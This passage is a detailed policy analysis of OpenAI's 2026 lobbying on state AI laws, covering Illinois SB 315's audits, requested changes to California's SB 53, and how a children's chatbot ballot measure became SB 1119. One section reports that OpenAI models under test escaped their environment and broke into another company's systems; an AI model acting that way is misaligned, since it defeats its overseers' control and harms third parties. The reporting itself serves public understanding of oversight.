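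The clause on other states' laws gives the point about coordination some basis, but the point about silence is hard to believe. The safe harbor was the center of the bill. The safety protocol and transparency report were required only of developers who wanted the safe harbor, so without it they would have had no reason to meet those requirements. OpenAI had also defended the bill in April, when a spokesperson told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

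During the same testimony period, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a successor to the bill that Anthropic had supported in April. According to Transformer, this was apparently the first time OpenAI had backed mandatory outside audits in a state bill, though Altman had asked Congress for independent audits in 2023. A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that OpenAI would do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. The legislature passed the bill by the end of May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

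SB 315 takes most of its definitions and duties from the California and New York laws. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a large developer's framework must address, among other things, risks from models that the company uses only internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology vendor.

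The Illinois act's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation. The ban prevents a patchwork of local rules within the state. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

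The audits check only whether a company keeps the promises in its own safety framework, so a company that promises little will pass more easily. But the act specifies the subjects a framework must cover, and an outside check is better than a company's own assurance.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws match. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share a structure but differ on deadlines and audits. A company that operates in all three states will have to meet the strictest version of each duty, so the resulting national standard is stricter than the one OpenAI accepted in California.

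OpenAI also supported each successive law at an earlier stage. It backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and praised the RAISE Act after Hochul had negotiated a weaker text. In Illinois, it endorsed SB 315 while legislators were still considering the bill and could still drop the audits.

### New requests to California in August and September 2026

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to go beyond the template. A month earlier, models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems, and SB 53 had not required anyone to disclose the incident. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web.

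OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, before release. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. But it defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that got past only its own developer's controls would apparently not count, though such a failure might give the earliest warning.

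The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving little time to act on it. Calvin welcomed its substance because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But he questioned the term "reverse federalism", writing that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". He has a point, since US states have often tried out laws that Congress later took up.

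On September 9 OpenAI endorsed four California bills at once. All four had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed them:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors.
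- SB 1119, Adam's Law, would protect children who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesize genes, and makers of benchtop synthesis equipment, follow federal screening standards.

For SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, the announcement mostly repeated OpenAI's late-August endorsement. OpenAI could no longer improve or weaken the text of any of the four bills. It could only make signing them somewhat easier for Newsom, who, by Lehane's account, worries about how regulation affects the AI economy.

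SB 813 required the largest concession. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would rather have the federal government require independent technical assessments, because it can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information, but he supported the bill "in the absence of federal action". The bill conflicts less with his July warning about technical reviews than it first appears, because California would designate the assessors and would not have to examine the models itself.

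Lehane's tone changed in the eight weeks between the two posts. In July he named three essential elements and warned against policy creep. In September he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts. He also listed a law on children's chatbots alongside laws on auditors and gene synthesis, although he had earlier treated youth protection as a separate subject. Grouping these laws makes it easier for OpenAI to present Adam's Law as a model for other states, but doesn't commit the company to supporting stricter chatbot bills elsewhere.

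OpenAI has also hired staff for campaigns in more states. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported three appointments. Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York and is a daughter of Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, would oversee the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House and then for Meta, would oversee the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan would lead policy on state cyber defense.

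The Southeast appointment addresses a weakness in the plan, which had so far worked only in states run by Democrats. Lehane is a former Democratic strategist, and Politico doubted how much influence he would have with Republicans. He suggested in the interview that laws in Republican states might emphasize children's safety more, and noted that OpenAI had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. If he is right, laws like Adam's Law may matter more to the strategy in those states than laws like SB 53.

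OpenAI has supported independent audits in a Massachusetts frontier safety bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts that bill and another in Michigan as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Support for this approach extends beyond Democrats and safety groups. In October, the conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

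### Whether OpenAI is co-opting the states

Politico described the plan as an attempt to "co-opt" the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI could not beat. It reported that the California and New York laws, passed after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists, largely reflect the company's preferred policies and create little new liability for catastrophes. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, describes reverse federalism as support for permissive laws in the largest states. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy* concluded that without federal rules, AI companies are "now dictating their own rules".

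The case of SB 3444 supports these critics. When OpenAI had a chance to help shape the law in a third large state, the first bill it backed would have limited developers' liability. SB 315 also resembles the privacy laws that Lehane took as his model, in that only the attorney general can enforce it and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

Others object to what OpenAI's leaders do elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that while Lehane promotes state laws, OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, which wants to preempt them. OpenAI had answered this criticism in June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), stating that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that it had no visibility into the network's operations, and that people should judge it by "what we say and do publicly". That standard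 is reasonable, but under it, OpenAI's public support for SB 3444 counts against the company.

Lehane responds to the broader charge by saying that government has "a really important role to play" and that OpenAI is asking for substantive rules. Calvin's comments suggest that this description became more accurate over time. He told Politico that everything before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". In Illinois, he had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the New York and California laws, without audits. He was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the audits, and he thought this looked more like "a deliberate reset". His opinion carries weight because he has had more reason than most to distrust the company.

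Matching laws can also work against the company that promotes them, because a state can copy a strict provision as easily as a mild one. After SB 315 passed, Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that outside audits had become "the new table stakes for any federal deal", and that each further state law would strengthen safety advocates' position in Congress. If OpenAI meant mild laws to satisfy the legislators who wrote the three laws, they have not done so. On September 4, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech called on AI companies to agree to an independently verified limit on the pace of frontier development, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

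### Why OpenAI changed its approach

No single motive explains all of OpenAI's decisions, partly because they came months apart. The deadlock in Congress best explains why OpenAI began working on state laws. Public pressure probably explains the reversal in Illinois, and the security incident explains the request to amend SB 53.

Lehane himself emphasizes the lack of federal legislation. He told Politico that with Congress stalled and the large states going to act, OpenAI saw an opportunity to get from the states the standards it had first sought in Washington. The timing supports his explanation, because OpenAI turned to the states after the moratorium failed in the Senate in the summer of 2025. But Congress was also slow in 2024, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though Wiener pointed this out. The stall in Congress also doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted audits, since it could have asked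 Illinois to copy the existing laws, as Calvin had expected it to do.

Public opinion helps to fill that gap. Lehane told Politico that strong safety rules could help halt or reverse growing opposition to AI. OpenAI disavowed the liability provision about a month after it drew public outrage, and Transformer's Shakeel Hashim wondered whether Lehane was "simply reading the room". OpenAI also gave up little by disavowing it, since experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

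Legal pressure is harder to connect to OpenAI's position in Illinois. The Raines sued in August 2025, but in April 2026 OpenAI still supported a bill to limit developers' liability. A coalition of states subpoenaed the company on June 12, 2026, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported, a month after OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The lawsuits over ChatGPT give OpenAI a much clearer reason to support Adam's Law, which deals with the kind of harm they allege.

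OpenAI gives a different reason for its September endorsements. Lehane wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". The strongest evidence for this is that OpenAI had also slowed its own research. It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, and it said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its August request also addressed the specific gap in SB 53 that its models had exposed.

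Still, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, two months before the incident. A jump in hacking ability is also a poor reason for supporting a law about teenagers and companion chatbots. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, offered a more cynical interpretation, that OpenAI gets to advertise how frighteningly capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for slowing them down.

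Regulation might also help OpenAI against smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a regulatory "moat". Monitoring every training run takes staff, technology and computing power, which OpenAI already has and a newer company would have to acquire. OpenAI had made a similar point about small developers in its August 2025 letter to Newsom.

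But SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, so a small one would not face the new requirements unless California also lowered the revenue threshold. Kimura's argument depends on the rules eventually reaching more companies, which Lehane opposed in his September post, asking for frontier requirements to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Anthropic, one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, also supported the Illinois audits and can afford them. And if OpenAI had mainly wanted to burden smaller companies, it could have tried to do so in 2024, but it fought SB 1047, which also applied only to developers that spent heavily on their models. These laws may give OpenAI a welcome advantage over small rivals, but there is little evidence that this is why it changed its approach.

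## How OpenAI moved from a ballot measure to the negotiated bill

OpenAI first agreed to detailed rules for children's chatbots in a ballot measure, more than a month before Adam's Law existed as a bill. In California, people who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot. If a majority of voters approves it, it takes effect without the consent of the legislature or governor.

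### Two rival measures and a merger

Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure in October 2025, soon after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill the group had sponsored. The measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, would have kept minors from using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit conversation (CalMatters, 2026). It would also have banned student smartphones in schools.

OpenAI responded with its own measure, which the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed on December 5, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. It largely repeated SB 243, the chatbot law that Newsom had signed that autumn, so it would have added little to what California already required of OpenAI. But it could have displaced Common Sense Media's stricter measure. Each measure provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would prevail, and a voter who simply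 wanted chatbots regulated might have voted for both. Critics called the filing manipulative.

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. "We wrote this initiative to protect kids," said James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media (2026), who welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Common Sense Media may well have written most of the text, but OpenAI's lawyer, Hiltachk, submitted it. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) amends the initiative he had filed for OpenAI in December, and he named himself as its proponent.

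Common Sense Media dropped the smartphone ban and the ban on chatbots capable of explicit talk, while OpenAI accepted independent audits, yearly risk assessments and other duties that went well beyond SB 243. Lehane explained in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that OpenAI needed such trust for its "societal license". KQED noted that he did not mention the lawsuits over suicides. It also reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had actively opposed AB 1064 the year before. This ties OpenAI to the campaign against the bill more directly than its membership in TechNet does, though KQED gave no specific example.

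The joint measure covered systems open to the public that mainly simulate human conversation, ChatGPT among them. Their providers would have had to:

- estimate each user's age range, and apply protective settings when they could not determine it;
- assess the risks to children every year, reduce them, and publish a child safety policy;
- keep a protocol for suicidal users and, in serious cases, notify parents who had linked their accounts to a child's;
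- give parents controls over memory, time limits and the use of a child's data for training;
- submit to yearly independent audits and send the results to the attorney general.

The measure also prohibited advertising based on tracking children across different services, and required a parent's consent before a company sold a child's data.

The ballot measure's text was weaker on romantic role-play than its announcement. Common Sense Media told the public that the measure would stop AI systems from manipulating children by simulating romantic relationships. The text only required companies to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play that was sexually explicit, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real relationships. A chatbot could still have played a teenager's boyfriend within those limits.

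### What the critics objected to

In a letter on February 4, eight advocates for children and consumers asked the chairs of four legislative committees to scrutinize the measure and pass a more thorough law through the legislature (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They objected most strongly to its definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Because a company had to assess and reduce only risks of severe harm, it could have ignored the risk that its chatbot would leave a child deeply distressed but physically unhurt.

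They also objected to the enforcement provisions. Only the attorney general could have enforced the measure, so families could not have sued under it. Penalties would have been $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was willful, and would have applied only to procedural violations. Bennett and colleagues believed that the measure would also have blocked class actions under any other law over harm that AI caused to children. Several families were already suing OpenAI, so such limits on private lawsuits could have been worth a great deal to the company.

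Some of their other points were weaker. They complained that a company would have to alert parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the text required an alert when there was a "material risk" of it. They suggested that an exemption for commercial use might cover ChatGPT, but it applied to systems used solely by businesses. Their objections about harm and enforcement don't depend on these readings of the text.

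The advocates were also angry about how the deal was made. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, leaving out groups that had lobbied alongside him for stronger laws. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan was more polite, telling KQED that she was pleased the two sides had joined forces but that the legislature's role "remains unchanged". Senator Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough, then said the legislature and the governor should handle the matter in public.

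Padilla also warned against writing chatbot rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise. The measure would have amended only the Business and Professions Code, and its official title was "Initiative statute", although CalMatters also described it as a constitutional amendment. It would still have been hard to revise. According to Bennett and colleagues, the legislature could have changed it only by a supermajority, and only in ways that furthered its purposes.

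### Why a ballot measure gives its sponsor bargaining power

That restriction largely explains why a ballot measure is useful in negotiations with a legislature. If voters had approved this one, legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to strengthen rules for a technology that changes every few months, and companies could have challenged the changes in court as contrary to the measure's purposes. To avoid that, legislators can pass a bill that the sponsor prefers to the expense and risk of an election.

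To trade a ballot measure for a bill, the sponsor must also be able to withdraw the measure before the vote. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) explains that the legislature created an "offramp" about a decade ago that allows this. Common Sense Media was open about pursuing both options, promising in January to protect children "by quick action in the legislature or by the voters in November".

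A sponsor's leverage in such a trade depends on whether legislators think its measure could pass. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on a successful measure that effectively exempted them from a state employment law. Most initiatives fail, however. Klaus and colleagues counted 2,152 since California adopted the process in 1911. Of these, 19 percent reached the ballot and voters approved 35 percent of those, or about one in fifteen overall. OpenAI could afford signatures and advertising more easily than most sponsors, but it would have had to campaign on children's safety while bereaved parents were suing it.

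Common Sense Media's tactics puzzled Bennett. He told LAist that advocates usually start with an extremely strong measure and use it to negotiate with the legislature. This measure was a compromise from the start. That approach made more sense for OpenAI, since a moderate measure that was hard to amend would have protected the company against a stricter bill later.

This bargaining power was also temporary. To reach the November ballot, the measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, verified by June 25. State officials recommended that sponsors submit signatures by April 17 if they wanted them checked by random sample. The threat of a 2026 vote therefore faded during the spring. By the time the legislature settled the final text of SB 1119 in August, OpenAI had no measure on the November ballot to bargain with.

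### From the ballot measure to SB 1119

The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on February 10. Two days later, Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision "not to go through with the ill-conceived ballot initiative". They promised to fight any bill that mirrored the measure.

OpenAI had not completely given up the measure. In mid-March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked the company to withdraw it fully. In April, *Companion chatbots* (2026), written by legislative staff for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had "paused the effort, although the ballot committee remains open". Keeping the committee open cost OpenAI little and left some doubt about whether it would resume the effort, at least until too little time remained to collect signatures.

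Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, five days after Fairplay's statement. The timing suggests that OpenAI dropped its measure in exchange for the legislature taking up the subject, but no published agreement confirms this. The legislators also had their own reasons to act. Newsom had promised a bill when he vetoed AB 1064, and Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had said in January that the subject belonged to the legislature.

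The detailed text probably came later. FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2026), which tracks the bill's progress, shows that SB 1119 sat in the Senate Rules Committee until Padilla amended it on March 25. The next day, Steyer praised the "new proposed legislation" of Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried a twin bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. The legislators sponsored both bills themselves, so neither OpenAI nor Common Sense Media had the formal role of sponsor, which Common Sense Media had held on AB 1064.

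Even so, the bills' authors started from the ballot measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *Companion chatbots* (2026), written by staff for a July 1 hearing on SB 1119, said that the two bills sought to "build on the framework proposed in the initiative". In places they kept its wording. Both the measure and the July bill required companies to consider the "known vulnerabilities of children" and "empirical data from actual use" when assessing risks, and to have crisis protocols with "timely in-service support". Both also set the audits to start 180 days after the attorney general adopted rules for them.

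The negotiated bill changed the parts of the ballot measure that had drawn the most criticism. It replaced "severe harm" with the broader term "covered harm", which included severe psychological harm, and gave injured children and their parents a right to sue. It also set default limits on a child's time with a chatbot, where the measure had only given parents a tool to set limits.

Others had proposed parts of the framework before OpenAI supported it. In December 2025, a month before the merger, 42 state attorneys general urged AI companies to accept independent audits and regular assessments of their effects on children. SB 243 had also contained an audit requirement until legislators removed it. OpenAI's contribution in January was its consent. Once it had publicly backed audits and risk assessments in a ballot measure, it could hardly tell legislators that the same duties were unworkable.

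### Supporters and opponents

Both bills moved quickly in the spring. Several committees approved them in the week of April 20, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026). The Assembly privacy committee passed AB 2023 by 13 votes to 2, and the Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 to 0 before the July hearing. The bills' authors kept the texts aligned so that both chambers could work on the same rules at once.

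By July the registered supporters of SB 1119 included Common Sense Media, Encode, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Los Angeles school district and Bennett's organization. Several of them had signed the February letter against the ballot measure. Children Now told the committee that the measure had contained "numerous loopholes", but it supported the bill that grew out of the measure. Encode had promised to oppose legislation that mirrored the measure but also backed the bill, presumably because so much had changed.

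Some groups wanted a stronger bill:

- The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported it but asked for a ban on training AI models on children's conversations.
- CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear prohibition on chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with children.
- Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover users of every age, though it also suggested audits every two years instead of every year.
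- The Children's Advocacy Institute, which had complained in April that AB 2023 did not go far enough, offered to support SB 1119 if the authors added elements of a New York bill modeled on AB 1064.

Most of the industry opposed the bill unless it was amended. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the standard for psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so widely in development and resilience. It also objected to the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning flattery strong enough to impair a child's judgment, and asked for a list of specific forbidden conduct instead. The committee's staff suggested clarifying the definition. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that yearly risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

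TechNet argued that the legislature should first find out whether SB 243 worked, since some of its duties had not yet taken effect. It warned that companies would have to follow two sets of rules on crisis protocols and reminders, and could face three overlapping kinds of enforcement over a single conversation. It also objected to fixed time limits on general assistants that a 17-year-old might use for school.

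The committee did not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Amazon as supporters or opponents. TechNet, a trade group that included OpenAI, argued that mandatory audits were costly, exposed company secrets and did not necessarily make products safer. But OpenAI had asked voters to impose such audits only six months earlier. By staying off the list, OpenAI avoided contradicting either its trade group or its ballot measure, and it could still support the final text.

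### The talks and the last week of August

Forlini reported in Fortune that the companies absent from the committee's list also took part in the negotiations, each with its own "key points". Forlini's unnamed source added that the talks "occasionally got heightened", but did not say when or between whom.

OpenAI told the authors that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no endless scroll and, according to the company's own data, most teenagers use it for specific projects. That was a sensible argument against copying social media rules. But the most serious allegations against ChatGPT concern long, intimate conversations, and an average across all teenage users is little help in assessing those.

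Forlini attributes only one concession to a particular company, Anthropic's exemption for services closed to minors. On July 1, the bill's definition of an operator excluded only colleges and employers that offer chatbots for their own students or staff. If Anthropic did win the exemption, it must have entered the bill in the last two months.

The most important changes to SB 1119 came at the very end, on Friday, August 28, when its authors amended the bill to narrow, among other things, when families could sue. Politico reported that Sam Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week to influence the legislation, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. OpenAI would not comment on the record about the outreach. A person familiar with the matter denied to Gizmodo that the two had spoken directly that week.

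Both accounts can be true, since Altman could have sought a conversation without getting one. The denial also did not cover earlier conversations, or contacts between OpenAI's staff and the governor's. OpenAI had O'Leary, Newsom's former chief of staff, working on the bill, so it could reach the governor's office without Altman. It told Politico that Newsom had spoken with a wide variety of stakeholders.

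The final votes came on Monday, August 31, and only four legislators opposed the bill. OpenAI published its endorsement shortly before the legislature finished.

### What OpenAI praised and what it hoped to revisit

Three days earlier, in a letter to Newsom dated August 28, OpenAI (2026) had said that it "strongly supports" SB 1119. The bill was amended that same day, which suggests that the company already knew roughly what the final text would be, though it does not show that OpenAI had made its support conditional on any of the changes.

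O'Leary, who signed the letter, praised seven requirements: determining users' ages, assessing risks before release, independent audits, protection from harmful content, tools for parents, crisis support, and limits on targeted advertising and the use of personal data. OpenAI had already agreed to counterparts of all seven in January, in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and O'Leary cited the company's "leadership" on that measure. The letter does not praise two of the legislature's main additions, the right of families to sue and the default time limits, although OpenAI accepted a law that included both.

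The letter also promoted ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched ten days earlier, on August 18. The product has break reminders, parental controls and other protections that resemble the bill's requirements. O'Leary wrote that such protections should apply automatically to users aged 13 to 17, as they already did in ChatGPT for Teens. Complying with a law is cheaper for a company that has already built much of what it requires, and OpenAI could now present its own design as the example for other companies.

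O'Leary focused most on memory, the use of earlier conversations in later ones. The July version of the bill would have required a child's chats to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to persistent conversational memory. O'Leary argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognize "concerning patterns" and apply its safeguards consistently, and praised policymakers for trying to preserve "responsible uses" of it.

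This argument has some merit, because a chatbot that forgets yesterday's conversation cannot detect that a child has mentioned suicide every night for a week. But memory also helps a chatbot sustain the kind of relationship that worried the legislature. The committee's July analysis quoted researchers from Oxford and two London universities who warned that the trend toward personalized chatbots "may perversely worsen mental health risks". Whether memory protects a child depends on what the company does with the patterns it finds.

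OpenAI also left itself room to ask for changes later. O'Leary wrote to Newsom that "continued study and collaboration" during implementation would offer chances "to improve key provisions", but did not say which provisions. Memory is the most likely candidate, given how much of the letter defends it. The public version, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), repeated the wish to improve key provisions and added the phrase about the absence of federal action, which was not in the letter.

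No public source shows who obtained which amendment. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Civil Justice Association had reason to want the narrower right to sue, which is also consistent with the ballot measure, since that would not have let families sue under it at all. Newsom's office may have asked for it too. Gizmodo wrote that Altman's role in the changes, if any, was unclear. Wicks said in the California State Senate's press release that the bill's authors had "held the line on the essential safeguards", which implies that the companies had pressed for more than they got.

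## What the law asks of the product, and how those rules changed

In the summer of 2026, California's legislators made Adam's Law stricter about what a chatbot may write to a child and more lenient about what it may keep from earlier conversations. They also required notifications to be off by default at all hours, allowed some advertising that the June drafts had banned, and gave companies an alternative to warning a parent when a child is in danger. Of these changes, the one on memory best matches what OpenAI argued for in public.

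SB 1119 had its basic structure by March 25, when it already combined duties for operators, a list of prohibited conduct, tools for parents and yearly audits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*. By June, SB 1119 and its twin, AB 2023, had detailed product rules. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) has the June 17 wording, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes nearly identical rules in SB 1119 as of June 25. The text that Newsom signed, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), differs from the June bills on almost every rule. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only two amendments in between, on August 17 and August 28, so legislators made all of these changes in the last two weeks of the session.

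### Age assurance

Section 21811 lets an operator either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. By April 27, the twin bill offered the same choice, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2023* (2026).

An operator that determines ages must start with the signal created by AB 1043, Wicks's 2025 law. As Eichen and Leong explain, the operating system of a phone or computer asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal that gives an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

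The signal works less well for someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser, because there is no app to request it. The June bills had no fallback for such cases. This rule is stricter in the enacted law, which adds a fallback taken from California's 2024 social media law, under which a company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The state attorney general proposed regulations on that standard in May and was due to finish them by the end of 2026. Eichen and Leong report that the draft would allow facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but not a user's own statement of age.

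Protecting everyone is realistic for a small homework app but hardly for a general assistant. A company that chooses this option must keep the children's default settings on for each user until it has "actual knowledge" that the user is an adult. Until then, a programmer using ChatGPT at work would lose access after two hours a day.

The age rule also starts before the others. Section 21811 has no later date of its own, so it applies when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, while the rules on design, advertising and data start on July 1. Also on January 1, SB 1119 repeals the parts of SB 243 that protect users whom an operator knows to be minors, such as the break reminders every three hours. For the first half of 2027, operators will have to find out which users are children, but neither the old protections for known minors nor the new ones will apply. SB 243's suicide protocol, which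 covers users of all ages, stays in force.

The repeal addresses TechNet's complaint that companies would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. Delaying the repeal until July 1 would also have addressed it, without leaving a gap.

### Companies that exclude children

The enacted text only partly supports Forlini's report that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the bill by pointing to its ban on users under 18. Most of the law applies only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined". But every operator must assure users' ages and is subject to the section on enforcement, and a company that bars children must publish how it does so.

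General assistants can count as companion chatbots. If Anthropic's assistant, Claude, does, Anthropic must check its users' ages and describe its method on its website. Eichen and Leong note that the draft regulations expressly reject an age limit in the terms of service as insufficient. Anthropic will also need evidence about its adult users, because it has to tell them apart from children to exclude the children.

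Anthropic is exempt from the rest of the law, including the risk assessments, the audits and the rules on time limits, memory and outputs. The June bills had no such exemption, so a company that bars children would still have had to study how its chatbot affects them. The exemption therefore mostly removed duties that made little sense. It is also open to any company. Character.AI, which faces several lawsuits over harm to teenagers from its chatbots, announced a ban on users under 18 after being sued, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and would qualify if it enforces the ban. Forlini's statement is true of most of the law's duties, but not all of them.

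The exemption may lead companies with few teenage customers to exclude minors because that is cheaper than building a separate version for them. Newsom wanted to avoid this outcome when he vetoed AB 1064. OpenAI has chosen to keep its teenage users, so it must follow every rule that Anthropic avoids.

### The crisis protocol

The June bills and the enacted law both require an operator to refer a child to a crisis service when the child expresses suicidal thoughts. They differ on when the child's parents must be told.

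Under the June bills, if a child's account was linked to a parent's, the operator had to notify the parent within 12 hours of a "substantial risk" that the child would suffer a covered harm. Covered harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. In its letter to the committee, TechNet mentioned a 24-hour deadline, probably from an earlier draft.

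The enacted rule applies only when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

- notify the linked parent as soon as practicable, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child about the notice;
- give the child a direct connection to 988, the national crisis line, or to an equivalent service.

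This is much looser. The 12-hour deadline is gone, and so is any duty to tell parents about risks other than suicide and self-harm. Even when the danger is imminent and a parent's account is linked, the statute lets a company choose between notifying the parent and offering a button that calls 988. However, Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and the California Senate's press release also describes parental notice as required in such cases.

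There were good reasons to narrow the June rule. Alerting parents to every "substantial risk" of a covered harm could have produced so many alerts that parents stopped reading them. The rule also had no exception for children whose parents are the source of the danger. But the enacted law excuses notice that would endanger the child, so that danger doesn't explain why a company may skip the parent in other cases. A referral helps only a child who uses it, and by OpenAI's own account ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to crisis resources many times.

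Legislators also added a duty that the June bills lacked. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also preserve, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and may not delete the child's account during that time. The duty to preserve records also applies after an operator warns a parent of an imminent threat. These records will help families learn what a chatbot wrote to their child, though the law does not specify how an operator should find out that a user has died.

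### Time limits and notifications

The time limits hardly changed. By default, a child may use a chatbot for one hour at a stretch and for two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The June bills applied the one-hour limit to a "single conversation", so a child might have reset it by opening a new chat. The enacted law applies it to a "single continuous usage session". This is clearer, but the law doesn't specify how long a break must be before a new session begins, so a child might be able to come back after five minutes, until the two hours run out.

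Only a parent can change the limits, and only from an account linked to the child's. Without a linked account, the limits stay the same, even for a user a week from turning 18. Legislators kept the limits despite TechNet's objections.

The rule on push notifications became stricter. The June bills prohibited them between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours on weekdays. The enacted law requires them to be off at all hours unless a parent turns them on. This is also easier to apply, because an operator does not need to work out a child's time zone.

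Some smaller provisions became weaker:

- Operators no longer have to tell a parent when a child changes a setting the parent had configured. This matters less than it seems, because children cannot change the main defaults themselves.
- Operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features every two years, starting by January 1, 2028. The June bills required a test every year.
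- Outsiders can report a safety incident to the operator, but they have lost the right to see summaries of other people's reports.

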